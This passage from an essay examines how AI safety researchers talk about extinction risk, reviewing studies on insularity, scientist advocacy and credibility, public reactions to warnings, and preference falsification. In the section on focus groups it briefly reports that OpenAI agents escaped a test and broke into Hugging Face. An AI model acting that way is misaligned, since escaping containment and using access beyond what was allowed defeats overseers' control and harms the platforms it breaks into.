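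Researchers had understandable reasons for building a separate community, since universities had shown little interest in the subject and academic publishing is slow. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who left behind academia's drawbacks and perhaps some of its strengths. Readers of MIRI's 2024 strategy argued about the same trade-off. One said that a team that wants to communicate in real time has to use platforms that allow it. Another answered that experts judge a journal article, whereas the judges of a blog post are "a collection of random people on the internet". Peer review has missed many errors, but it can bring in referees from outside the author's community.

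In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University examined ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their own limitations properly, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or any other external test of its main claim. With so small a sample, the true share of alignment papers that cite such a test could be as high as 28 per cent. Navaie also coded all the papers alone and had no comparison group of ordinary machine learning papers, many of which might have done no better. Still, the results suggest that authors who freely admit weaknesses may have nobody else looking for the ones they have missed.

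Navaie proposes a written code of eight principles. It includes a "disclosure ladder" with four levels, which gives a researcher with a dangerous result options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. It also includes a procedure for judging claims that something is an information hazard. The procedure addresses the main weakness of MIRI's policy, which left the institute to judge its own claims. As Navaie recognises, a laboratory that adopted such a code alone could be at a disadvantage, because its rivals could go on publishing without the extra work.

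### AI safety and AI ethics

The outsiders closest to existential risk research are AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as biased decisions, loss of privacy and the effects of automated systems on the people subjected to them. Both groups want to stop AI from hurting people, but their fields have developed largely separately.

In 2025, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured the separation between safety and ethics research by analysing 6,442 papers from twelve machine learning and language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields. About 5 per cent of the papers accounted for over 85 per cent of the links between them, so the connection depends on a few people.

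Some of that separation in co-authorship would appear by chance. If the two fields were the same size and researchers chose partners at random, half of all collaborations would stay inside one field. If one field were four times the size of the other, 68 per cent would. Specialists also tend to work with people who share their methods. Co-authorship is therefore a better measure of contact than of hostility, though it does not show whether researchers read each other's papers.

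Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways the camps deal with each other: radical confrontation, disengagement, compartmentalised coexistence and critical bridging (as summarised by Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026, in *Studying People to Study AI*). Only critical bridging involves engaging with the other side's arguments to improve one's own. Existential risk researchers can't be solely responsible for the gap, because confrontation takes two sides. Some ethicists have treated talk of extinction as a distraction from present harms, and some safety researchers have done the reverse.

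Bo and colleagues also surveyed 93 researchers in safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They asked about research on human subjects, such as experiments on whether people become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. Most agreed that such research was valuable, but technical researchers tended to value it less and to work across disciplines less often. Many participants had attended a conference meant to bring the disciplines together, so the survey probably understates the divide.

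Part of the dispute is over who may call their work AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition, on which any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts, including a study of biased hiring software. They find this definition in tension with how researchers and organisations in the field talk. A narrower definition may help a funder who cares only about extinction choose projects, but it also lets safety researchers treat the literature on harm from existing AI systems as outside their field.

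### Criticism in public

Anyone who complains that this community won't listen has to account for how much criticism it publishes. Karnofsky's attack on the Singularity Institute appeared on LessWrong, the site Yudkowsky founded, and somebody also shared the study by Ahmed and her co-authors there. Cremer's post appeared on effective altruism's main forum. In 2022 effective altruists held a contest for criticism of their own movement, received 341 entries and awarded $120,000 in prizes. Cryobiologists, by comparison, changed their bylaws so they could expel people who promoted cryonics.

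In interviews between March 2023 and February 2024, *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked experts within the AI safety community what big mistakes the field had made. Their answers included relying too heavily on theoretical arguments and being too insular.

This is good evidence that the field does not simply suppress dissent, but weaker evidence about how it treats outsiders. Karnofsky already took existential risk seriously, and Cremer and Kemp worked at two of the field's main universities. People like them know which arguments their readers will respect and how to phrase them. An ethicist or disaster researcher without that knowledge may be free to post on the same forum and still get no useful reply.

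An open forum also can't make up for unpublished research. In 2019, anyone could criticise MIRI on LessWrong for keeping its new programme secret, but they couldn't criticise research they hadn't seen.

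## The argument for restraint, premise by premise

Researchers who believed that AI might kill everyone often said something milder in public, because they expected a better hearing that way. Few of them set out the reasoning in full, but it needs four premises:

1. People take a speaker less seriously after hearing them say something strange.
2. For warnings and political advocacy, the loss is large.
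3. A speaker who gains standing through restraint can use it later to make the full claim.
4. Researchers who speak guardedly still think clearly about what they leave out.

If any of these premises is false, the argument is much weaker. A small loss of credibility may not be worth avoiding, credibility that nobody can use is worthless, and researchers who stop thinking about the worst outcomes will have nothing to reveal about them.

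### Weirdness points

In *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*, the psychologist Edwin Hollander (1958) wanted to explain why leaders seem to follow their group's norms closely and yet have more freedom than anyone to break them. He thought leaders gain this freedom by conforming first. A group gives a newcomer credit for behaving as expected and for being good at whatever the group does. The newcomer can use up that credit later by behaving oddly, and if it runs out, the others stop treating the person as a member.

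Hollander thought that status outside the group could also earn credit, and that a respected member loses less standing than a marginal one for the same odd behaviour. If so, talking about human extinction would have hurt Martin Rees's standing less than that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had no academic post.

In 2014 Peter Hurford, an effective altruist, popularised a similar idea under the name "weirdness points", of which everybody has a limited number. Someone who urges friends to give away half their income, become vegan, sign up for cryonics and support open borders will meet a lot of resistance, but might succeed by promoting only one of these. Hurford also recommended dressing conventionally and supporting more ordinary policies that would do almost as much good. According to *Weirdness points*, the economist Robin Hanson had already advised contrarians to conform in most ways and choose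 carefully where to dissent.

Hurford admitted that the evidence wasn't very strong, and Hollander's article proposed a theory without testing it. Hollander tested part of it in 1960 by planting an actor, who was nearly always right, in groups of students solving a problem. The students followed the actor's advice less if he broke the group's rules early on. But when Ralph Wahrman and Meredith Pugh repeated the experiment in 1972, the actor had more influence the earlier he broke the rules, although the students liked him less.

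In another well-known experiment, from 1969, Serge Moscovici and colleagues put two actors in each group of six and had them call blue slides green. When the actors did so every time, the other participants also said green in about 8 per cent of their answers. When the actors did so only some of the time, the figure was about 1 per cent. The actors hadn't earned any credit with the group first. People will discount a strange opinion, but someone who keeps repeating it can still have some influence.

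The comparison with a budget also leaves out how the credibility needed to make a claim changes over time. Saying that AI could cause extinction was much stranger in 2014 than it was after famous scientists had said it. A researcher who kept quiet in 2014 and spoke in 2024 would therefore have had an easier time even if keeping quiet had saved no credibility.

Advocates of restraint seldom mention Hollander's further observation that people expect different things of a leader than of a newcomer. A leader who plays safe when people want something new can lose status. An expert on catastrophic risk might lose standing in the same way by keeping quiet when the public relies on them for warnings.

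### How much advocacy costs a scientist

John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran the best-known experiment on this question in 2014 and published it in 2017. More than 1,200 American adults read a short biography of an invented scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. The researchers wrote six versions of the post. According to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*, these ranged from the plain finding that carbon dioxide had passed 400 parts per million to a call for limits on emissions from coal power stations.

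Wilson was about as credible when he called for action, even for limits on coal, as when he reported a finding. His credibility fell only when he recommended building more nuclear power stations, and then only slightly. Readers' trust in scientists as a whole barely changed. One of Kotcher's co-authors wrote in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* that conservatives thought Wilson less credible whether or not he advocated anything.

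So the fear that any advocacy ruins a scientist's credibility looks exaggerated, at least for a single polite Facebook post. The researchers didn't test rallies, civil disobedience or partisan remarks. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that Simon Donner, a climate scientist, welcomed the findings but said scientists shouldn't mistake them for a "green light" to say anything they liked.

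The effect of advocacy on a scientist's credibility seems to depend on what the scientist advocates. In *Controversy matters*, members of the same group studied 2,453 people's responses on four subjects, comparing a scientist who only gave information with one who also recommended a solution. Beall, Myers and colleagues (2019) later published corrected figures in *Correction*. Recommending a controversial solution lowered the scientist's credibility by 0.38 points for flu, raised it by 0.26 points for severe weather, and made almost no difference for climate change.

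A newer study, *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026), found clearer drawbacks to activism. The researchers asked Americans to compare two environmental scientists. In the first experiment, with 491 people, one scientist went to rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other gave public lectures and interviews. Participants rated the activist slightly less competent (5.44 out of 7, compared with 5.65) but agreed with both about equally.

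The second experiment, with 636 people, compared a scientist whom police had arrested for helping to block trains with one who taught and organised lectures. Readers rated the credibility of the arrested scientist's findings at 6.71 out of 10 and the other's at 8.15. The loss of credibility was more than twice as large among readers who weren't activists as among those who were. Readers also trusted the arrested scientist's field less, at 5.13 out of 7 instead of 5.52. A scientist's behaviour can therefore harm colleagues who had nothing to do with it, which is one of the better reasons for restraint.

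Even so, most readers thought well of the arrested scientist. And signing a statement or giving a frank interview about AI is much more like Wilson's Facebook posts than like stopping a train.

But all these scientists were warning about dangers that most of their colleagues accept as real. Readers may forgive a climate scientist for wanting fewer coal power stations and still laugh at a philosopher who says a computer could kill everybody. Researchers have to test messages about AI to find out whether readers react differently to them.

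### What blunt warnings about AI do

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest such test, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They did three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Each person saw either no headlines or five headlines with short summaries about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

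The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, but this result was borderline after correcting for multiple tests and didn't appear in the third experiment. Present harms worried people more than extinction did, whichever headlines they had read.

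Critics of existential risk research had argued that talk of extinction would distract people from present harms. This finding is good evidence that it doesn't, at least right after people read a few headlines. It doesn't show whether such talk diverts money or officials' attention, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) doesn't answer that question either.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, got stronger reactions with longer material. They gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of extracts from three published articles on catastrophic risk, one of which compared AI's likely power with that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, readers had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. For the view of AI's effect on society, the data were about 147,000 times more likely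 if opinions had shifted than if they hadn't. It was unclear whether readers became more worried about losing control of AI.

The other 718 people in the experiment read neutral articles about AI, some of which described it in human terms. The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues suggest that readers respond more to what a text claims than to its style. If that also holds for warnings, researchers who choose calmer words but keep the same claim won't change readers' reactions much.

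Nate Soares delivered the bluntest message in a March 2026 talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He and Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, surveyed the audience before and after the event (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then Kestin questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out or permanently disempower humanity if companies went largely unimpeded rose from about 50 to about 70 per cent. The average rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

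Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher figure afterwards and nobody gave a lower one. None of the ten self-described experts raised their figure, and two lowered it.

This audience is too unusual to generalise from. Its members had chosen to spend an evening hearing about a book with that title, and they started out far more worried than AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5 per cent. Some may also have felt they ought to agree with the speaker, who was one of the study's two authors. The study does show that a frank talk didn't put these people off.

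The evidence is less encouraging for campaigners. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction messages mobilised people least in every demographic group, while messages about jobs and children mobilised them most. They suggest that people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate an unprecedented danger to their own lives. They add that web searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots.

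These findings are compatible with the others, because a person can come to believe that AI is dangerous without doing anything about it. Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to talk about jobs and children because those subjects get people to act. This reason for restraint is different from the fear of looking foolish.

The AI experiments did not measure whether people think less of whoever gives the warning, which matters most for the argument about credibility. Hoes and Gilardi used headlines with no particular speaker, and neither Hou and colleagues nor Kestin and Soares asked the question. Nobody has yet repeated Kotcher's experiment with a scientist who warns of extinction. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a proposal for further message tests, says that even incomplete findings would add to the available evidence.

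### From "pitfalls" to "extinction"

The open letter that followed the Puerto Rico meeting in January 2015 mentioned only "potential pitfalls". On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed both, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement.

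By that autumn people were discussing extinction in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament, according to *Big bang, low bar*. In November Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Meanwhile, the editors of *Nature* complained of "fearmongering".

The public seemed to agree with the statement too. In 2023, 59 per cent of Americans endorsed it in a survey described in Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. Another poll that July put agreement among American voters at 70 per cent. Among those who disagreed, the most common reason was that other problems were more important, given by 36 per cent, while 23 per cent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction.

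By late 2026 such views were also common in politics. In a Quinnipiac poll that September, 73 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI.

A defender of restraint can tell this as a success story. Cautious people befriended leading AI researchers in Puerto Rico, wrote respectable papers such as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and by 2023 had enough standing to say "extinction" without being ridiculed. Dario Amodei's career fits the story well. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which he co-wrote in 2016, avoided extreme scenarios. In 2023 he signed the statement on extinction risk, and in 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent.

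But Yann LeCun also signed the mild 2015 letter, and in 2023 he didn't sign the statement and called the fear ridiculous. A cautious approach can bring people together without getting them to agree. The statement is also hard to classify. It named extinction openly, as blunt speakers had wanted, but it gave no probability and asked for no particular policy, as a cautious speaker would have advised.

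There are at least five other explanations for why people accepted the subject. The table shows what each would lead us to expect, and what researchers and journalists have found so far.

| Possible cause | What we should see if it mattered | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | People believe an extinction warning more readily from someone with a moderate record | No direct test |
| AI progress | Experts change their minds after seeing new abilities | Bart Selman in 2015 and Hinton in 2023 both gave this reason |
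| Incidents | A real failure persuades people whom warnings had not | Some, from focus groups in 2026 |
| Endorsements | A warning works better with famous names attached | Some, but mostly among liberals |
| Money | Places that got grants take up the subject before similar places that didn't | Large sums, but no comparison |
| Plain speech | Audiences move towards a blunt speaker | Kestin and Soares, with a self-selected audience |

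The case for progress is strongest for the events of 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Hinton left Google the following May so he could speak freely. He said he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more but no longer did, and he didn't attribute the change to risk researchers' courtesy.

The evidence about incidents and endorsements comes mainly from Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In July and August 2026, the firm ran two rounds of focus groups in which people reacted to scripts about AI. The first script said that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

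Between the rounds, details emerged of how OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The firm replaced the three men's warnings with an account of the break-in. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. The danger now seemed real to them, though it had sounded like guesswork in July.

Focus groups are small, and the firm also changed other parts of the script, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment. It does suggest that endorsements persuade only some audiences. Whatever standing Amodei had gained by 2026 didn't win over these conservatives. Participants in the second round also kept mentioning *The Terminator* and *2001*, partly because the new script admitted that the danger sounded like Hollywood. The message still worked, although researchers had spent years trying to avoid being associated with such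 films.

The Hugging Face incident happened in 2026, so it can't explain why people accepted the subject in 2023. Public campaigning probably can't explain it either. About 300 people came to a London march that PauseAI UK helped organise in February 2026, and the group called it the largest protest ever held purely about the risks of AI. But a few individuals had been speaking plainly for much longer. In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that the world should shut down all large AI training runs, and a reporter raised his argument at a White House briefing.

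The effect of restraint is especially hard to separate from the effect of money. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take the risk seriously. People trained with that money found jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government. Those institutions might not have accepted the money, or the people, if the researchers had sounded like Yudkowsky. But with so much money available, they might have accepted even rather clumsy researchers.

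Researchers could test whether speaking mildly at first makes a scientist's later warnings more credible. They would show readers an invented scientist's earlier statement, either mild or blunt, and then give everyone the same new warning about extinction. If Hollander was right, readers should believe the scientist with the mild record more. They might instead wonder why someone who had feared extinction for years had talked about pitfalls. A third group could read the mild statement followed by an explanation of what had changed the scientist's mind, which would show whether readers object to the earlier silence or only to an unexplained change.

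Somebody could check the history by asking the people who signed both documents when and why they became worried, and comparing their answers with old emails and talks. Signatories who were already worried in 2015 would be evidence that mild language hid existing agreement. If others became worried only after using GPT-4, that would suggest progress in AI changed their minds. Until someone does this, defenders of restraint can claim at most that it helped keep AI researchers and risk researchers talking to each other.

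### Speaking guardedly and thinking freely

The economist Timur Kuran uses "preference falsification" to mean misrepresenting what one wants or believes because of social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argued that such misrepresentation eventually changes what people privately think. Most people learn about complicated subjects from public discussion. If those who know the best argument for a view keep it to themselves, after a while few people could make it even if they felt free to.

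Kuran also explained why opinion can seem to change suddenly. Suppose ten researchers all privately want to slow AI down. One will say so regardless. The other nine will each speak only after a certain number of people have spoken: two, two, three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine. The first researcher speaks, nobody follows, and it looks as if nine out of ten are against slowing down. Now suppose one of the two who were waiting for two people becomes a little braver and needs only one. That researcher speaks, which is enough for the next, and so on until all ten have spoken, though hardly anyone's opinion has changed.

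Kuran used this kind of model to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. It might also apply to the 2023 statement, which let hundreds of people speak at once so that nobody had to go first.

Surveys of AI researchers give this idea some support, since respondents answer privately. The median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction was 5 per cent in both 2016 and 2023, though the questions weren't identical and many people didn't reply. If the typical researcher's private estimate hardly moved while public statements changed so much, many researchers may have kept their worry to themselves or never been asked about it. Progress still mattered, because researchers in 2023 expected human-level AI much sooner than before, and a 5 per cent risk is more urgent when it is closer.

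In December 2022 Katja Grace, who led those surveys, published an essay called "Let's think about slowing down AI". She pointed out that people who feared AI would destroy humanity had spent years discussing how to build a safe version first, and very little time discussing how to stop anyone from building a dangerous one. Many assumed that slowing down was impossible, so Grace listed technologies that people had limited or avoided despite their value, including human cloning, nuclear power and some kinds of genetic engineering.

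The essay is the best evidence that guarded speech had narrowed the field's thinking, but it isn't conclusive. Some people avoided discussing a slowdown because they didn't want to look like extremists or upset friends who worked in AI. Others had thought about it and expected it to fail, or to help less careful countries. Grace discussed both kinds of reason and couldn't say how common each was. Within a few months many more people were debating a pause, which suggests that people had been able to conceive of the idea earlier but that it had been unfashionable.

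The self-censorship that Soares and others noticed at MIRI before 2018 is more direct evidence. It came from secrecy, not fear of ridicule, but in either case people have less reason to develop an idea they expect to be unable to mention. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) treats the general difficulty of talking about existential risk from AI as a danger in its own right, because it might keep society from dealing with the risk. One cause of the difficulty is the association with science fiction. The paper's suggested remedy includes checking whether AI researchers feel comfortable saying honestly what they think.

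Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI company Conjecture, turned this into an accusation in an October 2023 essay, "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy". They said that many people in AI safety privately thought AI development should stop but publicly recommended something milder, such as companies' voluntary safety policies. They argued that this misled politicians, who can't respond to a danger nobody describes to them, and made anyone who spoke frankly look like an extremist.

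The point about extremists is their best one, and advocates of restraint tend to overlook it. When ten researchers tone down what they say, each protects their own reputation, but an eleventh who doesn't seems stranger than before. In Hurford's terms, the ten save their own weirdness points, but everybody else has to spend more of theirs to say the same things.

"Lying" was too strong a word for some of the people they had in mind. In the same month, Paul Christiano, who had studied how companies should write such policies, said publicly that the risk from rapid AI development was very large and that a worldwide, properly enforced pause would reduce it more than even very good policies could. He supported the policies because he thought they were achievable, and he did not hide his preference for a pause.

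Soares made a friendlier version of the argument in June 2025, in "A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger". He wanted people, especially those working in policy, to say what they really believed about the danger. He wrote that listeners pick up on embarrassment, so they will treat extinction as shameful if you mention it as though you were confessing to something, and are more likely to see it as an obvious and serious problem if you mention it as one.

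He had just seen this work better than he expected. He and Yudkowsky had sent their book to people outside the field, and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, was among those who praised it. The book became a best-seller when it came out that September. Some reviews were admiring and others scathing, but they appeared in major newspapers.

The book's success shows that frank speech about extinction could find a large audience in 2025, but not what would have happened in 2005. Soares encouraged people to be bold partly because Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies were already saying there was a problem. In 2012, Yudkowsky had been speaking plainly for years, yet Holden Karnofsky was complaining that Yudkowsky's institute had few impressive endorsements. Restraint may have been sensible in 2012 and a mistake by 2025, and people who have been cautious for a decade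 may not notice when they should stop.

### Tact, audiences and false alarms

Defenders of restraint answer the charge of dishonesty by saying, rightly, that nobody has to state their most alarming belief in every conversation. An engineer who gives a talk on cleaning robots doesn't deceive anyone by leaving out existential risk. But if a minister deciding whether to regulate AI asks a researcher how bad things could get, a muted answer will leave the minister relying on a belief that the researcher thinks is false. The researcher can use tact in choosing when and how to give an estimate of the danger, but a minister who asks needs to hear it.

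*Values in environmental research* reports two experiments suggesting that scientists who acknowledge their values may lose credibility, depending on whether the audience shares those values and whether the conclusions seem to follow from them. It also notes that scientists may have a duty to be transparent anyway. A loss of credibility isn't enough to decide whether scientists should be open when their audience needs the information.

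The defenders also point out that audiences differ, and they have a good deal of evidence for this. Hollander thought people have a separate balance of credit with each group they belong to. Kotcher's readers were members of the public, who don't hire scientists or review their grant applications. In interviews with 47 climate scientists for *Advocacy*, one concern was that advocacy could damage a scientist's credibility with colleagues as well as with the public. A young AI researcher in 2014 could reasonably have worried about how colleagues would react, even if the public would have listened calmly.

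That is a reason to choose examples and vocabulary to suit the listener, but a poor reason to give different listeners different estimates of the danger, because they can talk to each other. A researcher who tells donors that AI will probably kill everyone and tells engineers that it needs a little more testing will eventually face someone who has heard both claims.

Finally, defenders worry that an exaggerated warning will discredit a true one. Critics of nuclear winter used Carl Sagan's mistaken prediction about the Kuwaiti oil fires effectively against the theory. In AI, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a program that wrote passable paragraphs, in February 2019 because it feared misuse. It released the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and people have joked about the episode ever since. The damage to the credibility of AI warnings was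 evidently limited, since hundreds of experts signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI four years later.

People have also warned about nuclear war since the 1940s, and the danger hasn't come to seem silly because it hasn't happened. The warnings that most damage a speaker's reputation tend to be confident ones with a date. Someone who says that AI will kill everybody by 2030 will look foolish in 2031 if it hasn't, while someone who says there is a 5 per cent chance this century will not, and couldn't be shown wrong for a long time. So the fear of false alarms is a good argument against claiming more certainty than one has, but it gives a researcher who believes the risk is 5 per cent no reason to state a different figure.
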